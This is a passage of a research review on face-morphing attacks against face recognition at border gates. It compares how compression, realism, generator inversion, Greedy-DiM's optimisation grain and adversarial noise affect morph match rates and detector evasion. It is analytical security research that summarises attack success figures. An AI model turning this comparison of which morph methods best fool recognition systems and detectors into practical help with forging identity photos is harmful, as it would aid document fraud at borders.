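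The researchers then used a network trained with AdaFace to compare each compressed photo with its original and to test whether the compressed photo still matched other frontal photos of the same person. The table shows their results at a very strict false match rate of one in a million. The angles are calculated from the average similarities.

| Compression | Similarity to the original | Angle | Threshold | Genuine pairs missed, of 6,968 |
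|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0° | 0.586 | 32 |
| JPEG AI | 0.948 | 18° | 0.517 | 5 |
| WebP | 0.921 | 23° | 0.533 | 29 |
| JPEG | 0.920 | 23° | 0.517 | 22 |
| AVIF | 0.917 | 24° | 0.524 | 20 |
| JPEG XL | 0.865 | 30° | 0.504 | 56 |
| JPEG 2000 | 0.860 | 31° | 0.496 | 51 |
| HEIF | 0.860 | 31° | 0.524 | 49 |

The network does respond to the damage, which turns the embedding by 18° to 31°. The average score between photos of the same person also fell. Yet four of the seven methods produced fewer missed matches than the untouched photos. Andreas and colleagues suggest that compression also removes noise, which can make up for the lost detail.

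Part of that improvement comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each method. Compression lowered the highest scores between different people, so a lower threshold gave the same false match rate. A border gate with one fixed threshold would not get this benefit. (Only eight false matches determined each threshold, too, so the exact values are uncertain.)

The result at ordinary settings doesn't depend on this. At the false match rate of 0.1% that Frontex recommends, compression caused no missed matches. At a rate of 0.01%, the researchers also compared the compressed photos with pictures taken from other angles. Out of 39,857 genuine pairs, the misses rose from 4 without compression to between 6 and 34 with it. The thresholds in that test were nearly equal, ranging from 0.249 to 0.257.

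These angles suggest how a flaw of similar weight would affect a morph. At a gate using the looser ArcFace threshold, the midpoint morph from the earlier example could turn by about 68° before it failed, so it would still pass after a turn of 31°. At a gate using the stricter threshold, the limit was about 21°, so the morph would just pass after a turn of 18° but fail after one of 31°.

The rival account is therefore right about compression. The damage changes the network's output, but usually not enough to cross the threshold. Learned invariance is still part of the explanation, because it limits the turn to 20° or 30° even when the picture has lost nearly all its fine detail. Without it, the turn would be too large for any usable threshold to allow.

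It is less certain that ghost edges and seams turn the embedding by a similar amount. Training photos often contain compression but rarely ghosting, so a network may respond more strongly to ghosting. Some indirect evidence suggests that traces of morphing reach the later layers. Medvedev and colleagues describe earlier morph detectors that use features from networks already trained for recognition, which would not work if those features contained no trace of the morphing. However, some of these detectors also retrain the network, and others compare the suspect photo with a trusted one and may need only a difference between the two faces.

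Selfmorphs, which blend two photos of the same person, would allow a cleaner measurement of how blending flaws affect the score. They have the usual flaws but no second face, so if someone compared selfmorphs and the original photos against the same new probes, any drop in the score would have to come from the blending. Medvedev and colleagues used about 500,000 selfmorphs in training and labelled them as genuine, assuming that the features that identify a person survive the blending.

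## Do less realistic morphs match better?

In several experiments, the less realistic morphs matched better, some by a wide margin. This is unexpected if visible flaws barely lower the similarity score, because flawed and clean morphs should then match about equally well. Making a morph more realistic may reduce how well it matches. Or the flawed morphs may have come from methods that produce better matches for reasons unrelated to realism.

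### Two ways to draw the midpoint

The widest gap comes from Colbois and colleagues. They took the midpoint between two contributors' embeddings and trained networks to turn it into a picture. Researchers call this template inversion because a stored embedding is also called a template.

They did it with two networks. One draws the picture directly, at 112 by 112 pixels. The face looks realistic but its surroundings are very blurry, and Colbois and colleagues rate these images the least realistic of all the types they compared. The other network converts the embedding into the input for StyleGAN, an existing portrait generator, which then draws a sharp 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture with no easily noticeable artifacts.

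Each method needs a recognition network to invert. The researchers used ArcFace and ElasticFace in turn, and tested all the morphs on both networks at a false match rate of 0.1%. The table gives the morph match rates on two photo collections, counting each contributor's best attempt.

| Network attacked | Network inverted | Blurry, FRLL | StyleGAN, FRLL | Blurry, FRGC | StyleGAN, FRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
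| ArcFace | ArcFace | 97.54% | 51.58% | 89.88% | 42.76% |
| ArcFace | ElasticFace | 90.70% | 17.19% | 79.65% | 16.46% |
| ElasticFace | ElasticFace | 96.67% | 37.46% | 87.78% | 28.88% |
| ElasticFace | ArcFace | 91.75% | 41.93% | 75.09% | 28.20% |

The blurry morphs did better in every comparison. Their success rate also dropped less when the attacked network was not the one used to make the morphs. On ArcFace with the FRLL photos, it fell by seven points, while the StyleGAN morphs' rate fell by two thirds. The blurry morphs made with ElasticFace beat MIPGAN's on ArcFace (79.65% against 73.22% on FRGC), although MIPGAN had used ArcFace to make its morphs.

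On the FRLL photos, StyleGAN morphs made with ArcFace were better at fooling ElasticFace than those made with ElasticFace itself. Access to the attacked network should help, so the translator for ElasticFace was probably less accurate. If so, some of the gap between the two methods may also come from how accurately each one reaches the midpoint.

Colbois and colleagues ran the FRGC morphs through a detector built to recognise computer-generated images. Its equal error rate was 7.3% and 11.6% for the two sets of blurry morphs, and 6.7% and 5.6% for the StyleGAN morphs, so the visible blur did not make the morphs easier to detect. The genuine photos in this test came from a different collection, which may have affected the error rates. The detector's error rate on MIPGAN morphs was 0.2%.

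The researchers describe their results as a trade-off between realism and success, with one method biased towards fooling software and the other towards fooling people. But they also suggest a more mundane cause, the limited range of faces that the StyleGAN method could generate.

### Clean portraits that match poorly

StyleGAN builds an image in layers, from the overall shape of the head down to fine texture. In its standard input space, W, one list of 512 numbers controls all the layers, while in the extended space, W+, each layer has its own list. Many real faces have no close counterpart in W, so a recognition network may not match them to even the nearest face StyleGAN can generate from it. A morph that averages two of these generated faces may then resemble neither contributor.

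*Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues, 2022) found that less realistic morphs matched better in a test of four methods on the same pairs of people. The two landmark-based programs left noticeable ghosting, while plain averaging in W produced realistic faces with very few such flaws. The table shows the morph match rates for the FRLL photos at a false match rate of 0.1%.

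| Method | FaceNet | ArcFace | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based (OpenCV) | 83.3% | 59.8% | 39.7% |
| Landmark-based (FaceMorpher) | 64.5% | 57.6% | 23.4% |
| StyleGAN2, averaged in W | 5.9% | 9.8% | 3.0% |
| MIPGAN-II, their version | 47.2% | 32.0% | 15.9% |

On a second collection, FERET, none of these networks matched more than 2.4% of the averaged StyleGAN morphs. Sarkar and colleagues think landmark-based morphs do better because they still contain original pixels from both photos, whereas StyleGAN draws a new face that the networks treat as a different person. The match rates fit their explanation for StyleGAN, but it is doubtful that landmark-based morphs do better because of the original pixels, since morphs from later generators match almost every time without copying any pixels.

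MIPGAN came from a similar disappointment. Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *MIPGAN*, report that recognition software had verified only about half of their earlier StyleGAN morphs against a contributor. They blamed the method, which produced good-looking faces but did nothing to preserve the contributors' identities. MIPGAN therefore adjusts the generator's input to reduce the quantity

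$$L_{\text{id}} = \frac{(1-\cos\theta_1) + (1-\cos\theta_2)}{2}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles between the morph's embedding and those of the two contributors. This is smallest at the midpoint. Other terms in the objective work against ghosting and blur, so MIPGAN pursues a good match and a good picture at once.

When Sarkar and colleagues added such terms to the same generator, ArcFace's match rate rose from 9.8% to 32.0%, still only about half the rate Zhang and colleagues had reported. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that the original MIPGAN worked in W+ instead of W, and they point out that Zhang and colleagues had tuned the generator on the same photo collection they used for testing.

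The choice of space greatly affects how often morphs match. *On the Generation of Face Morphs by Inversion of Optimal Morph Embeddings* (Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel, 2025) compared plain averaging in W and W+. On FRLL, ArcFace matched 1.05% of the W morphs and 62.63% of the W+ morphs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones, was 26 for W and 24 for W+, where lower is better. By this measure the two sets were almost equally realistic, although ArcFace matched the W+ morphs about sixty times as often.

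### Morphs that people would easily spot

Hörmann, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Face Morphing*, built a generator with a fairly simple recognition network inside it. They trained the generator to produce realistic pictures with embeddings close to those of both contributors. Unlike most researchers in this field, they used everyday photos in which faces were turned in different directions, and they paired some people of different sex or ethnicity.

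Many of the morphs had artifacts that the researchers thought would make the manipulation easy for a person to notice. They consider this only a small disadvantage at automatic gates that do no plausibility checks.

When Hörmann and colleagues tested the morphs on the network used to make them, it matched between 95.7% and 100% of them to both contributors, depending on the generator version. ArcFace, which was not used to make the morphs, was harder to fool. The table gives its match rates for the generator version the researchers analysed most closely.

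| Photos | Compared with the source photos | Compared with new photos |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday (LFW) | 80.5% | 38.9% |
| Large age gaps (CALFW) | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Large differences in pose (CPLFW) | 83.9% | 31.3% |

The last column is the relevant one for a border gate. The morphs in the age-gap collection did best, probably because it pairs people of the same sex and ethnicity.

These rates depend on a lenient threshold. The researchers chose the one that gave the highest accuracy on a test with equal numbers of genuine pairs and pairs of different people, which gives false matches and missed matches equal weight. They say recent systems get about 92% of pairs right in the harder tests of this kind. If the errors were split evenly, such a system would accept 8% of pairs of different people, 80 times the rate Frontex recommends.

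At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace matched only 1.3% of the morphs, though Hörmann and colleagues do not say which photo collection this figure comes from. They add that under such difficult conditions, a threshold this strict would also reject too many genuine pairs for the system to be practical.

The 1.3% is therefore a poor guide to how a flawed morph would do with passport portraits, which all face the camera. Colbois and colleagues used frontal portraits, and their blurry morphs reached 97.54% on ArcFace at the same false match rate. Neither figure is good evidence of the effect of the flaws, because the two studies also differ in their photos, their generators and the networks that guided them.

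A comparison within the Hörmann study is more useful. The researchers trained six versions of their generator, and the two whose morphs they found most realistic also had the highest match rates on new photos in two of the three collections. In the third, two less realistic versions had slightly higher rates. If making morphs more realistic reduced their match rates, the most realistic versions should have had the lowest rates.

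Their design also shows how an objective can create flaws. They compared the morph with its contributors only on coarse features, because comparing finer ones could make the generator produce two noses if the contributors' noses were in different places.

### Does poor realism cause the stronger match?

A better test would keep the generator the same, improve the match and see whether realism suffers. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues did almost exactly this with both inversion methods from the earlier study, adjusting the input for each morph to move its embedding closer to the midpoint. The table shows match rates on ArcFace for the FRLL photos, with the StyleGAN adjustment made in W+.

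| Type of morph | Network inverted | Match rate before | Match rate after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | ArcFace | 97.54% | 100.00% | 270 | 271 |
| Blurry | ElasticFace | 90.70% | 98.86% | 270 | 268 |
| StyleGAN | ArcFace | 52.02% | 99.91% | 96 | 88 |
| StyleGAN | ElasticFace | 17.19% | 95.35% | 92 | 83 |

The StyleGAN morphs went from matching half the time to matching nearly always, while their measured realism improved slightly. They had matched less often before because the original translator put them too far from the midpoint, not because they were realistic.

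The limited range of W explains part of this. When the researchers searched only W, the match rate for the StyleGAN morphs made with ArcFace still rose to 88.77%, so W contains many suitable faces that the translator had not found. But for the morphs made with ElasticFace, searching W gave a match rate of only 56.32% on ArcFace, compared with 95.35% in W+. The wider space seems to matter most when the attacked network is not the one used to guide the search.

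*3D Face Morph Generation Using Geometry-Aware Template Inversion* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports a similar increase with a generator of three-dimensional heads. Adjusting the input raised ArcFace's match rate from 11.40% to 84.65%.

There is a sense in which realism can never help. Let $m(I)$ be the lower of an image's two match scores, and let $R$ be the set of images that look realistic. Then

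$$\max_{I \in R} m(I) \;\le\; \max_{I} m(I)$$

because the best image overall is at least as good as the best image from a smaller set. The two sides are equal if at least one realistic picture has the midpoint as its embedding. Since a network gives a vast number of different pictures nearly the same embedding, it would be surprising if all the ones near the midpoint looked wrong.

The adjusted StyleGAN morphs come close to matching as well as the adjusted blurry ones. Match rates near 100% make differences hard to see, so the figures here use a stricter count, which multiplies the two contributors' shares of accepted attempts. On the FRGC photos, with ArcFace as both guide and target, the result is 98.07% for the blurry morphs and 92.92% for the StyleGAN ones. With ElasticFace as the guide, the figures are 85.57% and 71.44%. The blurry method still has an advantage, but it is far smaller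 than in the original study.

The FID is only a rough substitute for human judgement, because it also rises when the backgrounds or facial expressions differ from those in the genuine photos, and the faces in StyleGAN morphs often smile. This is probably why landmark-based morphs with ghosting have a lower (better) FID than sharp StyleGAN portraits (43 versus 88). Comparing one method with itself, before and after adjustment, avoids most of this problem.

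Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues conclude that realism and match rate are "somewhat uncorrelated", and their figures support this. Among the ten methods that did not use ArcFace, those with less realistic morphs, as measured by FID, tended to have higher ArcFace match rates on FRLL, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. With only ten methods, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

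In one of their comparisons, the flawed morphs seem to match better. Landmark-based morphs that blend the whole picture, leaving ghosting around the head, matched both contributors on ArcFace in 99.21% of cases on FRLL and 95.48% on FRGC. When the program set the blended face into one contributor's photo, which removes that ghosting, the rates fell to 93.95% and 84.97%. But doing this also gives the morph that contributor's head and hair, which presumably makes it a worse match for the other.

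The researchers also printed and scanned morphs from the FRGC photos and tested them on a commercial product.

| Type of morph | Visible quality | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based, whole picture | Ghosting | 94.09% |
| Midpoint drawn by a diffusion model | Realistic | 91.39% |
| Blurry inversion, adjusted | Very blurry around the face | 81.44% and 82.82% |
| Landmark-based, face only | Little ghosting | 77.23% |
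| StyleGAN inversion, adjusted | Realistic | 70.84% and 74.61% |

The pairs of figures are for morphs made with ElasticFace and with ArcFace. The diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, produced realistic morphs that still came within three points of the ghosted ones. The look of the morphs poorly predicts their order in this table.

Realism affected morph detectors much more. Two publicly available detectors had equal error rates below 1% on the adjusted blurry morphs, but between 50% and 78% on the adjusted StyleGAN morphs. An equal error rate above 50% means the detector tends to score morphs as more genuine than genuine photos.

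### Newer generators

StableMorph, the 2025 method by Kabbani and colleagues, starts from Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator. The researchers adapt the generator to both contributors and then steer it with a blend of the two people's ArcFace embeddings. They never adjust the finished picture to raise its match score. The steering is essential, because without the embeddings the generator produced average-looking people who barely resembled the contributors.

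StableMorph images scored 96.5 for sharpness on FRLL, slightly above the genuine photos, and 75.5 on FRGC, where genuine photos scored 68.2. Their overall OFIQ quality score was about 85 on both collections, compared with 57 and 62 for genuine photos. Some StableMorph images still had defects, such as a hand in front of the face or the look of a painting.

Kabbani and colleagues tested the morphs on four recognition networks at a false match rate of 0.1%. They describe the results as comparable to older methods, including two landmark-based ones. StableMorph was slightly weaker on FRLL, but on FRGC its success rate fell much less as the number of networks it had to fool increased.

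A high quality score doesn't prove that a person would find nothing wrong with a morph. The researchers point out doubled irises and blurry nostrils in a sample picture from one of the landmark-based methods, yet that method's morphs had an average OFIQ score of 68 on FRLL, compared with 57 for genuine photos.

*Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model that other researchers had trained specifically to draw faces from ArcFace embeddings. It blends the two identities and controls the pose and background so that the picture resembles a passport photo. Here, too, the match comes from guiding the generator rather than adjusting each picture against a score.

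They tested Arc2Morph on three commercial products, again at a false match rate of 0.1%. On FEI, a collection of real faces, 98.7% of Arc2Morph's morphs matched both contributors on all three products. The rates for seven landmark-based methods ranged from 70.2% to 95.9%. On portraits of invented people, Arc2Morph's rate was 63.6%, while the rates for six landmark-based methods ranged from 55.8% to 74.0%.

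Arc2Morph's lead on FEI may come partly from the blend proportions. The landmark-based sets included both even blends and blends with only 30% of one contributor, and uneven blends match less often. If all the Arc2Morph images were even blends, the comparison favoured them. Another test, with success rates close to 100%, is even less informative because its probes came from the same generator as the morphs.

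Photos from working border gates, including gates at the airports in Lisbon and Athens, are a more convincing test. Di Domenico and colleagues used them with six recognition systems and again found that Arc2Morph outperformed both the landmark-based morphs and the other generated ones.

In their study, averaging the two ArcFace embeddings directly, which gives their midpoint, worked less well than converting each embedding into the generator's input format and averaging there. On the portraits of invented people, the overall attack score was 0.854 for the direct average and 0.886 for the other method. The midpoint is the best possible target only for the network that defines it, and these morphs had to fool three different products.

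The evidence for high match rates is stronger than the evidence that a trained officer would accept the pictures. Di Domenico and colleagues show photorealistic examples, but they didn't measure image quality or how often people spot the morphs. Kabbani and colleagues measured quality only with software.

Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between realism and match rate. The clean morphs that matched poorly came mostly from methods that averaged faces in a generator's input space without checking who the result resembled, or that aimed for the midpoint and missed. When researchers controlled the same kinds of generator more accurately, match rates rose and the images looked no worse. Landmark-based morphs never had this problem because averaging the photos themselves preserves features of both people, though it also leaves ghost edges.

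## Can visible noise itself produce the match?

A doubled iris in a landmark-based morph is a by-product of blending. It does not produce the match, since the morphs that Seibold and colleagues made without ghost edges still matched both contributors. Visible noise in an adversarial morph may be different, because it can come from a program adjusting the image to raise its scores on a recognition network. The noise may only accompany the match, as a ghost edge does, or it may contain the pattern that raises the score. If it contains that pattern, removing the noise and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged should lower the score.

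### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that someone has computed in order to alter a neural network's output. It is often too faint to see. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave a simple explanation for its power in 2014. Over a small enough range, a network behaves almost like a weighted sum. If $s(x)$ is the match score of an image $x$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to its $i$-th colour value, then

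$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the effect of that value on the score. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has $n = 37{,}632$ values. Suppose that none of them may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The score rises most if the program adds $\varepsilon$ wherever $w_i$ is positive and subtracts it wherever $w_i$ is negative. The total increase is then $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$, because every value contributes a little and nothing cancels out.

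Suppose that changing a single value by one brightness level moves the score by 0.000005. Changing all 37,632 values by two levels, each in the direction that raises the score, would then raise it by 37,632 × 2 × 0.000005, or about 0.38. That would lift a score of 0.1 to 0.48, well above the looser ArcFace threshold of 0.198. The effects of random grain of the same strength mostly cancel out, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{37{,}632} \approx 194$, or about 0.002.

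The strength of the grain in a picture doesn't reliably predict how much it changes the match score. Changing pixel values by two levels out of 256 would be practically invisible but could still change the score, while much coarser grain might not change it at all.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so attack programs usually take many small steps and recompute the weights after each one. The changes don't have to cover the whole picture. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes AdvFaces, which learns to alter particular regions such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and produces better-looking images than two older methods.

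The midpoint images from Kelly and colleagues look like only one of their contributors, yet they show that a signal people don't notice can produce a match with a second person. Optimising each image individually raised the match rate on ArcFace from 47.9% to 61.1%, even though ArcFace had not guided the optimisation. After 200 rounds, further optimisation improved scores only on the network that guided it.

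### The film grain in Greedy-DiM morphs

Greedy-DiM, a 2024 method by Blasingame and Liu, provides the clearest candidate for visible noise that produces a match. It builds on DiM, the diffusion method they introduced in *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks*. DiM turns both contributors' photos into noise, blends the two noise images, and averages the two lists of numbers that describe the faces. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step until a morph remains.

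At each step the model predicts how much of the picture is noise, and subtracting that prediction gives a rough preview of the finished face. Greedy-DiM has an ArcFace network compare the preview with both contributors. It then adjusts the prediction to reduce a quantity called the identity loss:

$$L = d_a + d_b + |d_a - d_b|$$

Here $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the distances from the preview's embedding to those of the two contributors, each equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity. The first two terms reward closeness to both people, as in MIPGAN, and the last penalises the program for favouring one of them. The sum of two numbers plus their difference is twice the larger number, so the formula reduces to

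$$L = 2\max(d_a,\, d_b)$$

For example, if the distances are 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 1.2, and only reducing the 0.6 can lower it. The program therefore always works on the weaker match, which also determines whether a morph counts towards the morph match rate.

Blasingame and Liu tested the method on 489 pairs of similar-looking people. At a false match rate of 0.1%, AdaFace, ArcFace and ElasticFace each matched 100% of the morphs to both contributors. None of the other methods in the comparison, including three landmark-based ones, reached 100% on all three systems.

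The morphs also had a consistent fine noise that the researchers compare to film grain. They suggest, without testing the idea, that the noise is a by-product of the optimisation and encodes information that tricks the recognition network, much as an adversarial perturbation does.

Visible noise could plausibly produce the match. DiM can only produce images that its generator can produce, while Greedy-DiM can in principle reach any image, including a face covered in computed noise. Shrinking the image to 112 by 112 pixels can remove a thin ghost edge, but it probably wouldn't remove this noise. The guide network presumably received shrunken previews too, so changes that disappear in resizing would not have reduced the loss.

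The grain may also be simply a side effect of the optimiser. It is a common type that changes each value by a similar amount whether the value matters a lot or a little, so it could leave grain all over a picture even if most of that grain hardly affected the score.

### What the match rates reveal about the grain

Blasingame and Liu also made a simpler version of Greedy-DiM, which only chooses among 21 blends of the two faces at each step. Its morphs lack the grain, yet the three networks matched between 93.87% and 95.71% of them. The grain was evidently unnecessary for most pairs, and could have been necessary only for the 21 to 30 pairs, depending on the network, on which the simpler version failed.

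Visible noise may play an even smaller role in the match. Blasingame and Liu's *AdjointDEIS* (2024) uses the same identity loss and the same collection of morph pairs, but adjusts only the starting noise and the averaged description of the two faces. The diffusion model still generates the whole image from these, which leaves less room for noise that the model wouldn't produce by itself, yet almost all of the morphs matched.

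| Method | What the program adjusts | AdaFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiM | Nothing | 92.23% | 90.18% | 93.05% |
| Greedy-DiM, simpler version | Choice of blend at each step | 95.71% | 93.87% | 95.30% |
| AdjointDEIS | Starting noise and face description | 99.80% | 98.77% | 99.39% |
| Greedy-DiM, full version | Predicted noise at each step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Webmorph (landmark-based) | Nothing | 97.96% | 96.93% | 98.36% |

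AdjointDEIS and the full Greedy-DiM differ by one to six morphs out of 489. Greedy-DiM matched in 98.77% to 99.59% of cases before the researchers tried other optimiser settings. They found the settings that gave 100% by testing on these same three networks, so the last percentage point deserves little weight.

In AdjointDEIS, the pictures began to look distorted when the program took steps ten times larger than in its best run, but the match rates stayed about the same, at 98.77%, 98.98% and 98.77%. With equally large steps but a much cruder estimate of their direction, only about 2% to 3% of the morphs matched. The distortion seems to have been a side effect in these tests, and the match depended on the accuracy of the adjustments.

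Several variations on Greedy-DiM give further clues. The first row of the next table is the method before its final tuning.

| Variation | AdaFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity loss with ArcFace as guide | 99.59% | 98.77% | 99.59% |
| The same plus a perceptual loss | 99.18% | 99.18% | 99.39% |
| Perceptual network as the only guide | 93.05% | 89.37% | 93.66% |
| Distance to the midpoint instead of the identity loss | 83.84% | 73.21% | 80.37% |
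| Random noise as the starting point | 70.14% | 75.05% | 63.80% |

A perceptual loss uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. Adding this loss, which should discourage grain that the contributors' photos don't have, barely changed the match rate. If the loss removed the grain, this is strong evidence that the grain is unnecessary for the match. But the paper does not report how much grain was left, so the loss may have been too weak to have much effect.

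When only a perceptual network guided the optimisation, the match rates fell to roughly those of unoptimised DiM. The improvement therefore depends on information from a face recognition network. The optimiser could have put that information into the grain or into the shape of the nose and eyes.

The best clue that the grain itself produces the match comes from tests with a random starting point. DiM normally starts from a blend of the two photos' noise, which preserves many details of both people. When it started from random noise instead, a faster version of DiM matched in only 2% to 4.5% of cases, while Greedy-DiM still reached 64% to 75%. The optimisation in Greedy-DiM evidently added much of the identity information. However, the model still had the averaged description of the faces, and the optimisation may have improved the facial features rather than hidden identity in the grain.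 It also didn't fully make up for the loss of the blended starting point, which would be odd if it could put any identity into the grain.

(The poor result for the midpoint is surprising, because the midpoint is also the ideal solution of the identity loss. A version that measured straight-line distance to the average embedding instead of an angle did almost as well as the identity loss. Two objectives with the same ideal answer can apparently lead an optimiser to quite different pictures.)

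The three test networks were similar to the guide, an ArcFace network. All four had the same 100-layer architecture, but the test networks were trained on different photos, and two of them also used a different training formula. Noise that works on one network often works better on similar networks than on dissimilar ones, so this is a fairly easy test for an adversarial signal to pass. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the match depended only on quirks of the guide network.

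The test was also easy in other ways. The pairs were selected for similarity using ElasticFace, from only 102 people. Each person had two frontal photos, one neutral and one smiling. One went into the morph and the other served as the probe, so a morph needed only two successful comparisons. Several probes per person under varied lighting might have shown whether the grained morphs were any more robust than the clean ones.

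### What the grain does to morph detectors

If the grain looks odd to people, a morph detector might also find it easily. Blasingame and Liu trained a detector separately on three types of morph and measured its equal error rate on others.

| Morphs tested | Trained on landmark-based morphs | Trained on MIPGAN-II | Trained on DiM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiM | 82.84% | 54.90% | 0.98% |
| Greedy-DiM, simpler version | 52.94% | 36.76% | 6.37% |
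| Greedy-DiM, full version | 37.75% | 34.31% | 17.16% |

The detector trained on landmark-based morphs did better on the grained morphs than on the other two types, but it still made errors on more than a third of them. The detector trained on DiM did worse on the grained ones. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine photos, it missed none of the DiM morphs but 42.65% of the full Greedy-DiM morphs.

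The full version's pictures clearly differ from DiM's in ways that matter to a detector, and the grain is only one of the differences. Other DiM morphs have bright red blotches, caused by colour values outside the permitted range, and the full Greedy-DiM avoids them. A detector that had learned to identify morphs by their blotches would miss the full version's morphs for that reason alone. None of the three detectors was trained on Greedy-DiM morphs, so the results don't show how easily a detector that was could detect the grain.

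In *Adversarially Perturbed Wavelet-based Morphed Face Generation* (2021), O'Haire, Soleymani and colleagues deliberately used adversarial noise to fool a morph detector. They split each warped photo into 64 layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail. They averaged the two photos' coarsest layers, kept the stronger of the two values at each point in the others, and reassembled the picture. The detector, trained on 4,000 morphs, had been nearly perfect, so they perturbed their morphs until it classified them as genuine photos.

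The researchers measured how well the detector separated perturbed morphs from genuine photos, on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. It scored 67% on one photo collection, 24% on another and 2% on the third. On the last two, it tended to rate the morphs as more genuine than the real photos. The perturbed and unperturbed morphs scored above 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of visual similarity, so people would hardly notice the change.

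This noise targeted the detector and played no part in the match. The morphs resembled their contributors because of the earlier blending. An almost invisible pattern was enough to reverse a network's decision in these morphs, which makes it harder to assume that the visible grain in Greedy-DiM must serve a purpose.

### Would adversarial noise survive the trip to the gate?

Even if the grain helps in a laboratory, it would have to survive printing, scanning and compression, then work on an unfamiliar recognition system. Most of the recent research concerns other attacks, such as noise that protects people's photos from face recognition by preventing a match. The mechanism is similar, but raising a morph's similarity to two particular people is harder.

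Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, added protective noise to 3,000 celebrity portraits. They made and tested the noise with the same ArcFace network and varied only the preprocessing. In one attack, the average similarity between a protected photo and its original was −0.58 when the system used the face detector the attack was built around. When the system used Dlib's detector, which crops the face differently, the similarity was 0.56. An unaltered photo would score 1, so changing the crop undid nearly three quarters of the effect.

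Across all the combinations, using a different face detector cut the success rate by up to 78 percentage points. The noise also interfered with the attack by slightly shifting the box that the original detector drew around the face. In the example above, this shift alone raised the similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. Croft and colleagues recovered some of the losses by optimising the noise for several kinds of preprocessing at once.

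The method of resizing mattered much less. (There was one exception, which the researchers don't discuss. One of the three attacks had almost no effect when they built it around a method that copies the nearest pixel.)

All three networks in the Greedy-DiM test received images aligned and resized in the same way. The test therefore didn't show whether any effect of the grain on matching would persist with a different crop, which a real gate would probably use.

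Compression is another obstacle. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, lists weak resistance to JPEG compression, resizing and filtering as a general limitation of adversarial noise. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tested three kinds of adversarial noise on face crops compressed to 512 to 1,024 bytes. With standard formats, compressing to a smaller size removed more of the noise, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in nearly every test. Passports may use JPEG 2000, but their photo files are much larger, so more of the noise would probably remain.

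Adversarial noise can survive damage to the image. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), perturbations built around ArcFace still worked on other networks after blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, although the results varied with the network and the type of damage.

Changes to the face itself may survive image processing better than changes to individual pixels. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) alters the identity inside a diffusion model before the model generates the image. Compressing the images, resizing them and reducing the number of colours weakened the effect only slightly, which the researchers attribute to their changes being meaningful facial features. Their first objective left visible artifacts around the eyes and mouth. A refined one made the faces look more natural and the attack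 more effective.

Attacks that generate a new face can also transfer to commercial systems. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) produced faces that looked different from a target person, but Amazon's CompareFaces service accepted them as that person more than 93% of the time at its default threshold. Their method relied on how recognition networks arrange faces instead of adding noise to an existing photo. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to impersonate one person, had an average success rate of 85.9% on four research networks. Neither attack had to match two people, as a morph does.

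In the most relevant test on morphs, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues printed and scanned optimised inverted morphs, and a commercial product still matched most of them. But the researchers had optimised these morphs by adjusting the inputs to their generators, so the test can't show whether grain like Greedy-DiM's would survive printing and scanning.

A coarse visible pattern can itself affect a face recognition score in the real world. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey, symmetrical forehead patch out of soft blobs, using only the scores from an ArcFace network to decide where to place each blob. The patch worked in physical tests and also on FaceNet, which was not used to design it. Its soft blobs should also survive blurring much better than fine grain. However, the patch was meant to stop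 a person from matching their own photo, which is easier than making them match somebody else.

### How to test the grain

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Take a Greedy-DiM morph, filter out the grain while preserving the shape and colours of the face, and compare both versions with new photos of the contributors. The effect of the grain on a match score is

$$\Delta = s(\text{morph}) - s(\text{morph without grain})$$

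The scores matter more than the match rate here, because a morph could lose half its similarity to a contributor and still pass a loose threshold.

Filtering also removes some genuine detail, so a drop in the score wouldn't be conclusive. The test should therefore also apply the filter to morphs from the simpler version of Greedy-DiM, which have no grain. If their scores fall just as much, the drop comes from the lost detail, not the lost grain. A further check is to add the extracted grain to one copy of a clean morph of the same two people, and to another copy add a shuffled version of the grain with the same strength but no coordinated pattern.

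| Image | If the grain produces the match | If the grain only accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-DiM morph without its grain | Clearly lower score | Almost the same score |
| Clean morph with the grain added | Higher score | Same or slightly lower score |
| Clean morph with shuffled grain added | Little change | Little change |

The grain could also raise the match score slightly. This seems most likely, because the optimiser favours pixel changes that raise the score, but the clean morphs show that most pairs can match without them. Kabbani and colleagues also obtained strong matches from a diffusion model without adjusting the finished pixels.

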